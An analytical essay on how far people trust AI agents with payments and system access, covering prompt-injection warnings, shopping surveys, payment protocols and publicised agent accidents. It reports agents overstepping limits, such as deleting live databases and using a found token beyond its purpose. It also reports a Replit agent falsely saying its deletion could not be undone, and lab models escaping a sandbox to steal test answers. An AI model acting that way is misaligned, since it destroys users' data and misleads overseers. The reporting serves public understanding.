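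The objection is that users can do little with some of these warnings. OpenAI told people to weigh the tradeoffs before giving the agent information but did not tell them how often attacks succeeded. It asked them to monitor the agent, though planted instructions can be invisible to a person viewing the page. Confirmations help with purchases and emails, but only if people read them, and the coding experiments suggest that many would not. If an attack succeeds, the user may lose money or private messages, even though only the vendor could measure the risk beforehand.

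A warning is most useful when it suggests something the user can do, such as running the agent logged out for a task that needs no account. But warnings are a poor substitute for limits that work even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's pilot had such a limit, which blocked financial sites, and OpenAI blocked downloads in Atlas and logins in its cloud browser. OpenAI's replacement for Atlas supports downloads, and its cloud browser now allows logins. Its help pages for these products explain the remaining confirmations but give no success rates for attacks, so users cannot tell whether OpenAI relaxed the limits because the agents had become safer or because it was willing to accept more risk.

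## Will people let an agent spend their money?

OpenAI's cloud browser prompts users to confirm each payment, even on sites where they have already allowed the agent to work. Most people say they would want that check. In several polls from late 2025 and early 2026, only about 10 to 15% of respondents would let AI place orders, or choose and pay for something on its own. Other surveys found much higher shares, mostly because their questions were about something else.

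### More use, but no less worry

Pew Research Center, an independent American pollster, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, according to Faverio and Kikuchi's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026), and 52% in June 2026. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who use chatbots grew from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

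Wider use has therefore not made Americans as a whole less worried about AI. But Pew's question is a poor measure of attitudes to agents, because someone who fears for their job would say they are concerned about AI and might still be happy to let an agent reorder laundry detergent.

The independent polls about spending are more recent, and each asked a different question, so they don't show a trend. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 American adults which shopping tasks they would trust AI with. About 65% would trust it to compare prices, but only 14% to place orders for them.

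The polling company Ipsos found a similar divide in March 2026 among 7,954 people in 15 countries who had heard of AI tools. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 27% had used AI to research a product and another 43% would consider it. Only 9% had let AI buy things automatically, while 24% would consider it and 52% would not. About two-thirds of respondents in China had let AI buy automatically or would consider it, compared with 16% in Japan.

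The same people were much more open to a narrower kind of automatic purchase. When Ipsos asked about AI that watches a price and buys when it drops, 12% had used it and 42% would consider it, so 54% were open to it, compared with 33% for automatic purchases in general. With a price watch, the buyer has usually chosen the product already, and the AI only decides when to buy it. Many people seem to object less to an agent making the payment than to it choosing what to buy.

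### Why the payment surveys disagree

Companies that sell payments, advice or marketing have published many of the other surveys. For the most widely quoted one, Visa commissioned the Harris Poll to survey 2,065 American consumers in May 2026. *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026) reports that about 72% had used an AI assistant, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and 61% would trust Visa to do it.

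The gap between 23% and 61% is less informative than it looks. "Generative AI" is a kind of software, with no single company for a customer to call, whereas Visa is a familiar brand and many people know that their card comes with some fraud protection. Some of the 61% may have meant only that they expected Visa to refund them if something went wrong, not that they trusted an agent to buy the right thing.

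An earlier Visa survey found a much smaller advantage for payment companies. According to The Paypers, 35% of Americans in that survey trusted AI that works through a payment network, while 28% trusted independent agents. That 7-point gap came from a question about a type of company, while the 38-point gap in the later survey came from a question that named Visa.

The two Visa surveys don't show that confidence fell, because they asked different questions. In the earlier one, 38% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase on its own. The later figure, 23%, measured trust with payments. Visa announced in a press release that trust was "accelerating" the arrival of agent purchases (Visa (2026)), but a single survey can't show that either.

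Accenture, a consulting firm, asked 25,590 people in 16 countries how much they would delegate to an AI agent. Its report, *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh et al., 2026), found that 74% would have an agent carry out specific instructions, such as returning a pair of shoes. Only 32% would let it choose what to buy if they approved the payment themselves, and 9% would let it choose and pay within limits they had set. The report opens with the finding that 74% would trust their own AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them, but few of those people can have meant a purchase they wouldn't see beforehand, since only 9% would let an agent both choose and pay.

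At the other extreme, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction. That figure could include people who would let an agent reorder printer ink and nothing else. When Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers about particular product categories, no more than 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any of them, even household supplies.

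| Survey | Sample | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 1,287 US adults | Trusting AI to place orders | 14% |
| Gartner, January 2026 | 322 US consumers | AI making the purchase decision, in the most favourable category | 11% |
| Wright and colleagues, January 2026 | 25,590 people, 16 countries | An agent choosing and paying within set limits | 9% |
| Ipsos in Wilson, February 2026 | US adults | Full purchasing autonomy | 15% |
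| Ipsos in Wilson, March 2026 | 7,954 people aware of AI, 15 countries | Automatic purchases, already used or would consider | 33% |
| Visa in Forestell, May 2026 | 2,065 US consumers, about half asked about each brand | Trusting generative AI with payments | 23% |
| Visa in Forestell, May 2026 | The same survey | Trusting Visa with agent payments | 61% |
| Croud in ConsumerAffairs, August 2026 | US consumers | AI buying something without approval of that transaction | 69% |

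The surveys in the table used different questions, countries and samples, so the rising figures don't establish that trust grew rapidly during 2026. Ipsos also left out people who had never heard of AI tools. When surveys asked whether AI could decide and pay on its own, the share who agreed stayed between 9% and 15%.

The sponsors benefit from different results. Visa gains if people distrust AI with money but trust Visa, because AI companies then have a reason to put Visa's name on the checkout. Accenture sells advice on preparing for agents, so it benefits when clients think customers are about to start using them. These interests are a reason to look at the exact question before the headline, but they don't make the answers false.

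### What a signed permission can and cannot do

Payment companies have tried to make delegation safer by limiting what an agent can spend and recording what the user allowed. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of shared rules for agents, shops and banks. Its central idea is the mandate, a digitally signed record of the user's permission.

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes under $120. In the original design, if the user is present, the agent finds a pair and the shop returns a cart with the exact item and price. The user approves the cart, and their device signs it with a secret key. The shop and the bank can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the item or price since the user signed.

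If the user wants the agent to buy while they are asleep, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions such as the type of shoe, the price limit and a deadline. This gives the agent much more freedom. A mandate for "running shoes under $120" that omits the size would cover a pair that doesn't fit.

A valid signature shows what the user approved, but not whether they read it or whether the agent chose well. If an instruction planted on a web page steers the agent to a dishonest seller, the user may sign the resulting cart without noticing anything wrong.

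OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a different approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. When the buyer confirms a purchase, the payment provider issues a token, a code that stands in for the card number and works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A thief could not use a stolen token in another shop, whereas a stolen card number works almost anywhere.

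The card networks use tokens too. Visa's tokens let an agent pay without seeing the card details, and Forestell wrote in September 2026 that more than 150 card issuers were testing such payments. Visa also has a protocol that helps shops verify agents (Visa), because fraud systems built to stop bots often block agents working for real customers. Mastercard said it would bring its scheme, Agent Pay, to Microsoft's Copilot Checkout.

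Spending caps are cruder but easy to understand. In OpenAI's hypothetical cheesecake example from 2023, a $50 cap would have stopped the agent from buying a plane ticket to Japan, but not from buying $50 worth of the wrong flour. Most people who expect to use shopping agents want low caps. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov ran with Visa, 81% of likely users would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation.

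Confirmation at checkout should work better for shopping than permission prompts do for coding. A developer may see a hundred prompts in a day, many of them shell commands that are hard to interpret, while a shopper might see two or three in a week, each with a product, price and delivery address that anyone can check. Approval fatigue comes from repetition, and most people don't buy things often enough for it to set in. If agents began to handle every small household purchase, that advantage would shrink.

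### Who pays for the wrong purchase

None of these controls settles who bears the loss. American law generally presumes that an agent's payments are authorised, even mistaken ones. A mandate could help a consumer dispute a payment. For example, if they signed for a flight on 3 May and the agent booked one on 5 May, the record proves the mistake. The mandate could also hurt them, because a signed cart is strong evidence that they agreed to whatever was in it. Law and contracts still determine whether the shop, the bank or the agent's developer must refund the money.

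People likely to use agents disagree about who should be responsible for an unwanted purchase. When YouGov asked who should bear primary responsibility, 33% chose the company offering the AI service, 28% the user and 22% the AI developer. Banks seem to favour holding the user responsible. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) links to a November 2026 TechCrunch report that more banks were telling customers who use agents that they were on their own, even if hackers struck. Shoppers who have heard this from their bank have a real financial reason to be cautious, whatever the agent's error rate.

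The new protocols also cover only a small part of agent shopping. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a report by the fraud-prevention company Forter, found that 20% of agent orders went through a commerce protocol in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of the others went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. A virtual card or a wallet with a spending limit can still protect the buyer there, but the shop receives no mandate stating what the buyer wanted.

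### The short life of Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI gave the public an early chance to pay inside a chatbot by launching Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. It started with American sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants that use the shop software Shopify were due to follow soon.

Instant Checkout was a cautious kind of agent purchase because the buyer still made the final decision. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how it worked. A shopper asked for a product, ChatGPT recommended some, and the shopper confirmed the delivery details and paid without leaving the app. The retailer shipped the goods and handled returns. Even people who would never let an agent buy alone could have used it.

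OpenAI withdrew it after about five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal to 4 March 2026. Mishra's (2026) *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* reports that OpenAI turned instead to apps inside ChatGPT that retailers run.

The removal is weak evidence about whether the public would trust a chatbot with money, because hardly any shops had joined. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reported that Shopify's president told investors the day before the removal that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools.

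There is also some evidence of weak demand. In a March 2026 survey of people in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI to answer questions, buying something inside the chat was the least common use, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. That result partly reflects how few products were for sale there.

Retailers were still limiting agents that autumn. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) described retailers as divided over how much to let agents do, and said Amazon was blocking other companies' agents. A retailer may fear fraud, or may not want another company's software between it and its customers.

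### What agents actually bought

Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. By then, Muse, a free assistant that can shop, accounted for about half of the agent orders Forter detected, less than three months after Meta launched it.

That growth started from a very small base. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. On those figures, agents handled about one dollar in every 2,000.

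Other estimates differ widely. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) estimates that agents placed about one order in 6,150. *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the American sales, attributes to Forter the figures of 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of total order value. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Forter's finding that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for an ordinary one, because larger orders should make up a higher share of value than of orders. The exact share is uncertain, but every estimate is well below 1%.

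Far more people say they have used a shopping agent. In an EY survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, 10% said they had used AI agents to buy products in the past six months (*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026)). Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* puts usage at 6% and reports that 58% were open to the idea. Some respondents may have counted an ordinary subscription, or a chatbot that sent them to a shop, as an agent.

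But the surveys and the sales figures can both be right. If 9% of shoppers each let an agent place one of their 50 online orders in a year (an invented number), agents would place about 0.2% of all orders. A survey that only measures whether people have "used" an agent can't distinguish those who tried one once from those who rely on one.

The size of the orders is harder to reconcile with what people say they want. Most of the likely users in the survey by YouGov and Visa set their limit at $100, yet the average agent order was more than double that. According to 25号观察, travel orders averaged $509 and restaurant and food orders $119. A few expensive trips can greatly raise an average, and early users are probably bolder than most people. Many buyers may also have approved the purchase before the agent paid. Forestell wrote in September that the vast majority of shopping agents still kept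 a person involved, so a $500 order does not mean that the agent spent the money unsupervised.

### Why spending lags behind coding

By the time Muse appeared, Anthropic had already made auto mode the default for most individual Claude Code subscribers. There are several possible explanations for the difference between coding and shopping, and some have more evidence than others.

The most intuitive explanation is that losing money is visible and personal. A wrong charge appears on the buyer's own statement, while a developer's mistake usually falls on an employer or a project, and a bad line of code may go unnoticed for months. The low spending caps people ask for fit this explanation. Ipsos asked 557 Americans who might let AI buy for them, depending on the product or the cost, how much they would let it spend. About half chose less than $50, and only 8% chose $250 or more. Fear of fraud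 adds to the concern, since nearly one in five consumers had been scammed in the past five years, according to PYMNTS's *Shoppers Are Ready for AI to Steer the Cart*.

Wright and colleagues found that fully autonomous purchasing appealed most for recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities, at 12.5%, compared with 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies. Choosing an insurance policy is tedious, but a bad choice can be much more expensive than the wrong brand of rice, so fear of loss alone does not explain the difference.

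This suggests that the benefit matters as much as the danger. A coding agent can save a developer hours of work, while a shopping agent that takes over the checkout saves a few clicks, because online shops have worked for decades to make paying easy. 25号观察 argues that the slow part of shopping is deciding what to buy, and that AI can help with this without handling the payment. Behaviour on American retail sites fits that argument, as people were taking the AI's advice and then paying for the product themselves. In March 2025, visitors who arrived from an AI tool were 38% less likely to buy than other visitors, but a year later they were 42% more likely to, according to Adobe data in FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop*.

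Many people don't want to hand over the decision either. Only 25% of the people EY surveyed hoped that companies' use of AI would leave them with fewer decisions to make, while 57% hoped for lower prices. Some people enjoy shopping, so they have less reason to delegate it than a chore like cleaning up a folder of old builds.

Payments are also harder to undo than changes to files under version control. A developer can restore yesterday's files in seconds without anyone's permission. Shoes can often be returned, but the shopper has to pack them, post them and wait for the seller, and may lose the full price of a non-refundable hotel room. PYMNTS found in May 2026 that people wanted more human oversight of payments and irreversible decisions than of product searches (PYMNTS's *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026)). That distinction is sensible, and it counts against the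 idea that people relax about agents in general once they have used them for something.

Lack of practice is also a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. In June 2026 YouGov found that 28% of Americans would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, including 52% of those who used AI at least daily and 8% of those who never used it. Practice may build trust, or people who trusted AI from the start may use it more. Telling these apart would require following the same people over time. Stripe's head of economic research told the *New York Times* that people who buy through agents seem to be coming back, but that leaves out everyone who never tried.

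A refund guarantee would help distinguish between these explanations. If an AI company or a bank promised to cover any purchase the user had not wanted, people held back by fear of loss should start delegating soon afterwards, beginning with cheap, routine goods. People who see little benefit would keep buying groceries themselves and might use an agent only to renew their insurance.

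## What did the publicised accidents change?

When a coding agent deletes a live database, the owner often posts about it, whereas usually only the buyer, the shop and the bank know about a wrong purchase. Several posts about deleted databases became news between July 2025 and September 2026. If people were learning from evidence, they should have become more careful afterwards, at least about granting the kind of access involved in these accidents.

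### Two deletions in 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and hosts software from plain-English instructions. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

The agent could do this because Replit gave the app a single database for testing and live data. Lemkin says he had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order 11 times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the order was only an instruction that the model could fail to follow. After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it.

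SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and offered a refund. In a post quoted by The Stack, he pointed out that Replit kept backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The greater danger was therefore that Lemkin would believe the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered, and give up. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

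Masad promised separate databases for testing and live data, and they were still separate in December 2026. According to Replit's documentation at that time, the agent could not modify the live database and could read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure still reach the live version when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. These restrictions protect customers who don't know what happened to Lemkin, and they work even if the model ignores an instruction. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

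On 18 July Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust Replit again", according to NDTV, but he kept using it. After 125 days of building with the agent, SaaStr had more than ten live apps with over 750,000 uses. In 2026 he interviewed Masad on stage at SaaStr's conference and described how agents built on Replit handled much of its marketing and dealt with more than 100 sponsors. One agent had emailed 331 investors, SaaStr reported.

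The separate databases gave Lemkin a good reason to trust Replit with data again. They didn't make emails safer, and nobody can roll back a message sent to 331 people, but by then he also had months of experience with the agents' work as evidence. He is one enthusiastic customer who appears on stage with the vendor, so his change of mind may not be typical.

The second accident involved Antigravity, a coding tool that Google released on 18 November 2025. Nine days later, a Greek photographer who called himself Tassos M was using it to make a program that sorted photos. The agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, but its command, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, deleted everything on his D: drive, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he could not recover the files. He had copies of most of them on another drive, according to The Register's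 *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025).

Reddit users criticised Tassos for turning on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted some of the blame but called the responsibility "shared" with a company that had built no protection against obviously dangerous commands. Google had advertised the tool to hobbyists as well as professionals, and Tassos knew only a little about web programming. A permission prompt would have helped only if he had noticed that the path in it meant the whole drive, so a rule against deleting an entire drive would have helped him more.

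Google told The Register that it was investigating, but announced no change in that reply. Tassos said he probably wouldn't use Antigravity again. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, another user reported that the tool had wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026. That report is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, Antigravity could still cause this type of accident eight months later.

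### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make the changes that caused the outage (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence (The Decoder).

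Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it. Both sides can be right, because the permissions determined how much damage was possible and the agent took the action that caused it. To compare the risks, we would need to know how often agents and people make such errors when they have the same permissions. If an engineer would make the error once in ten years and an agent once a month, it would be true but misleading to say that "the same issue could occur" with either. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates.

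Amazon denied that AI was to blame, but it began requiring peer review for access to production systems. It may have tightened its rules further in March 2026, after more outages on its shopping site and app. According to Nolan, an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing an internal email, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

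Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such approval rule, that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. The rule would be the best example of a large employer restricting agents after accidents, but the company and the press disagree about whether it exists.

### Live databases, spring 2026

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent began to destroy the site's live system, including a database with years of course data. Nolan traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that by letting it both make and carry out the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

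Jer Crane reacted very differently when an agent deleted the live database of his company, PocketOS, on 24 April 2026. Car rental firms use its software to manage bookings. Crane blamed two vendors, Cursor and the hosting company Railway. He described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. By Crane's account, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, and searched for a login token that would let it do so. In an unrelated file, it found one that Crane's company had created to manage web addresses. The agent used the token to send Railway the command to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring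 confirmation, in nine seconds by Crane's account. The backups were deleted along with the data.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. While the data was still missing, he wrote in a post that Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he wrote that Railway had restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive finding out, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). People who read only the first post would not have known that the data was recovered.

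Railway confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduced the command and acknowledged that deletions sent this way took effect at once, while deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. The company extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware read this as an apparent admission of some responsibility. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab said that narrower ones existed, while conceding that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

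The reason the agent deleted the volume is less certain. Crane published its "confession", listing the safety rules it had broken, but Futurism cautioned that his account relied heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. A model asked about its mistake generates a plausible answer from the text of the session, and that answer may not describe what caused the action. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. The confession Crane published does show that the rules were in the text the model received and did not stop the deletion.

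Crane wanted vendors to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete itself, such as a text message. Railway's delay probably protects better against approval fatigue, because it gives people two days to notice that the database is missing instead of requiring them to spot the problem when they confirm.

### Accidents with less evidence behind them

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a scratch database for this and empties it first. The agent had given it the address of the live database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables.

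This mistake would be hard to catch at a permission prompt, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison and was dangerous only because of one address later in the line. Unlike the Replit agent, this agent reported the damage accurately and without being asked. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

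The evidence is weaker still for an accident in September. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's project in 103 seconds. The story was based on a Reddit post that is no longer online. It appeared six weeks after Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, but one unverified post is not enough to tell whether the change made such accidents more or less common.

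### Alarm about laboratory tests

The most alarming accidents publicised in 2026 happened in AI companies' own tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access nine days later, and Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute followed with disclosures in August, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

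These incidents are poor evidence about the risk of letting a coding agent tidy a folder, because the models were working on difficult test problems, including cybersecurity challenges. They are more relevant to how much people should rely on sandboxes, which many users treat as their main protection once they stop reading permission prompts.

Public alarm, if there was any, did not delay the move away from prompts. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on 7 August, eight days after it disclosed its own incidents. The company based that decision on other evidence, mainly its tests of how well people and auto mode caught dangerous commands.

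### What moved afterwards

The table compares the accidents by who confirmed them and what followed.

| Accident | Who confirmed it | What came back | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Victim and vendor | The data, through a rollback | Agent can no longer modify live databases |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Victim; Google said it was investigating | Most files, from the victim's own copies | None announced in Google's reply |
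| Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon, which disputes AI's role | The service | Peer review for production access |
| Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | Victim | The database, with Amazon's help | He urged others to add safeguards |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Victim and hosting company | All the data | 48-hour delay on deletions |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Victim only | Most of the data | None known |
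| Claude Code, September 2026 | Nobody | Unknown | None known |

When vendors changed their products in response to an accident, they made that particular accident harder to repeat or easier to undo. Neither Replit nor Railway returned to having a person approve every action. Anthropic may have followed the same pattern. In June 2026, three months after the press reported Grigorev's accident, Claude Code's auto mode began to block commands that tear down cloud infrastructure, though the timing alone does not show that his case prompted the change. Two months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default.

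This is some evidence that part of the growing confidence was justified. A Replit customer in late 2026 was less likely to lose a live database than Lemkin had been. But the improvements addressed only the kinds of failure that had already happened. Railway's delay does not help someone whose agent deletes a database at another hosting company or sends the data to a stranger.

The accidents did not stop developers from adopting agents. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who used agents nearly doubled between 2025 and April 2026, a period that included the first four accidents in the table. The accidents may still have slowed adoption, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them.

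Better evidence would compare people's behaviour just before and just after an accident, but no vendor appears to have published such figures for downloads, cancellations or permission settings. Cursor, for example, could check whether fewer people let its agent run commands without asking for approval in the week after Crane's post. Surveys can't replace this comparison. Answers to Pew's general question about AI barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, and too much else happened that year to attribute even a large change to a few database deletions.

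### Do people grant less after a mistake?

An experiment in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It used responses from 203 of the 205 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share their data with various tools. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

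In five of the 20 questions, the agent made a mistake by asking for data the task did not need, as when a booking tool wants a passport number for a domestic flight. Participants were more cautious with these requests:

| Participants who | No mistake | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Never chose "always share" | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Never chose "never share" | 32.0% | 21.2% |

When faced with a mistake, about 17 more people never chose "always share", and about 22 more chose "never share" at least once. The design may explain part of the first effect, because participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" if the mistaken requests came from only five questions. The second effect is more convincing, because more people chose "never share" even though they would also have had fewer chances to do so.

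Even so, participants shared unnecessary data in about 38% of cases when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and in 78% when they thought it was needed. The researchers had reminded them with every question that the agent or its tools might ask for more data than they needed, so people would probably be less careful in ordinary use.

The experiment also only compared people's answers to requests with a mistake and to requests without one. It did not test whether seeing a mistake made people stricter about the next sensible request, so it measured something narrower than loss of trust. Refusing to give a passport number for a domestic flight is good judgment and need not reflect a lower opinion of the agent. Nobody lost data in the experiment, and a real deletion would presumably make a stronger impression.

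The results are therefore compatible with the growth in use. People may refuse a request that looks wrong but keep using the agent for everything else, as Lemkin did after a far worse experience. Most users have also never had a serious accident, and one they read about is much easier to discount than their own. Wu and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI and used it more tended to share more data, although they may have been more willing to share from the start.

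### Blaming the user

Many of the victims had done something a careful engineer would avoid. Tassos let the agent run commands without approval, Grigorev let it make changes to a live system, and PocketOS kept a powerful token in an ordinary file. Commenters often focused on these errors. In a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one reply assured customers that if they didn't leave their key in a random file "like this guy did, you should be fine".

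That reply reassures readers who consider themselves careful. If Crane's carelessness caused the deletion, they have learned nothing about the agent and have no reason to restrict it. Nearly every accident includes some error by the user, so a reader could follow all of them without changing their opinion of the tools.

The reassurance is weaker than it seems, because several victims did not know about the flaw that harmed them. Crane thought the token could only manage web addresses. SaaStr wrote that they had not realised the app's test and live versions shared a database. Readers who feel safe may have a similar token on their laptops.

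However, the advice to keep backups and limit credentials is sound. Lemkin and Crane recovered their data from copies that the agent had not destroyed, and Tassos still had most of his files on another drive. Backups help whether the cause is a model's mistake, a planted instruction or an employee's error, and no vendor can promise that its model will never issue a bad command.

Standard advice has limits too. Backups do nothing about a leaked password. A narrower token might not have saved PocketOS, because Railway's project tokens limited which project and environment a program could reach. The token was meant for managing web addresses for the company's live services, so one restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the database there. Crane's demand for tokens limited to particular actions would address this problem.

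Advice about prevention also does not settle how risky the tool is. If a company markets an agent to hobbyists, the mistakes hobbyists make with it are part of the product's risk. Tassos would learn very little from an error rate measured only among experts with perfect backups.

Blaming the agent can protect a vendor as well. Railway's chief executive attributed the PocketOS deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token, which blames both the software and the customer. Ahmed (2026) argues in *'Going rogue'* that such language suits AI companies because it makes human responsibility harder to see. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls this "accountability laundering", in which designers, companies and users can each suggest that someone else was responsible.

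The companies' actions are more informative than their statements about who was at fault. Amazon attributed its outage to user error but then added a review requirement. Railway pointed to the customer's token but then changed how deletion works for everyone. Both evidently thought that better advice to users would not be enough. Railway's 48-hour delay now also protects customers who have never heard of PocketOS and have forgotten that one of their files contains a token with full permissions.

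## How much of what goes wrong is reported?

Crane's deleted database became news because he wrote a post about it. A developer who loses a folder and restores it from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Researchers have collected reports of agents' failures from public sources, and by September 2026 one collection held 487 records. Coding agents had millions of users by then, so either serious failures are rare or most go unrecorded, and the collections cannot show which.

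### What the collections contain

Zhong and colleagues took 205 of their 290 reports of file misuse from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report a program's faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and an American government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Someone confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. The other 132, almost half, do not describe an accident. Of these, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated damage.

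Forty percent of cases were at least partly permanent, 23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss. This finding needs the same caution, because it covers demonstrated attacks as well as confirmed harm.

Auto-approve was involved in 80 reports, or 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with the checks off. These similar shares don't show that auto-approve makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 harnesses and end in March, and one unattended session may contain far more actions than a supervised one. The counts for each product aren't a reliable ranking either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub Copilot in 28, but Claude Code may have had more users running agents on their own files, or users more inclined to file bug reports.

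METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, collected a narrower set of 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In each, an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. METR chose 18 from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards for new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The last two came anonymously from companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

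Anthropic makes up a large share of the list partly because it is open about incidents, and a company that published nothing would hardly appear. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that succeeded would be less likely to be listed. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

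*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 344 cases, of which 188 involved no attacker. Cyera drew them from 7,246 raw records from incident databases, research, the security press and practitioners, using Claude to clean and group the records and then reviewing the results by hand. It acknowledges that its sources favour dramatic public incidents. It also estimates that the controls it recommends would have prevented most of the cases, a claim that helps to sell its products.

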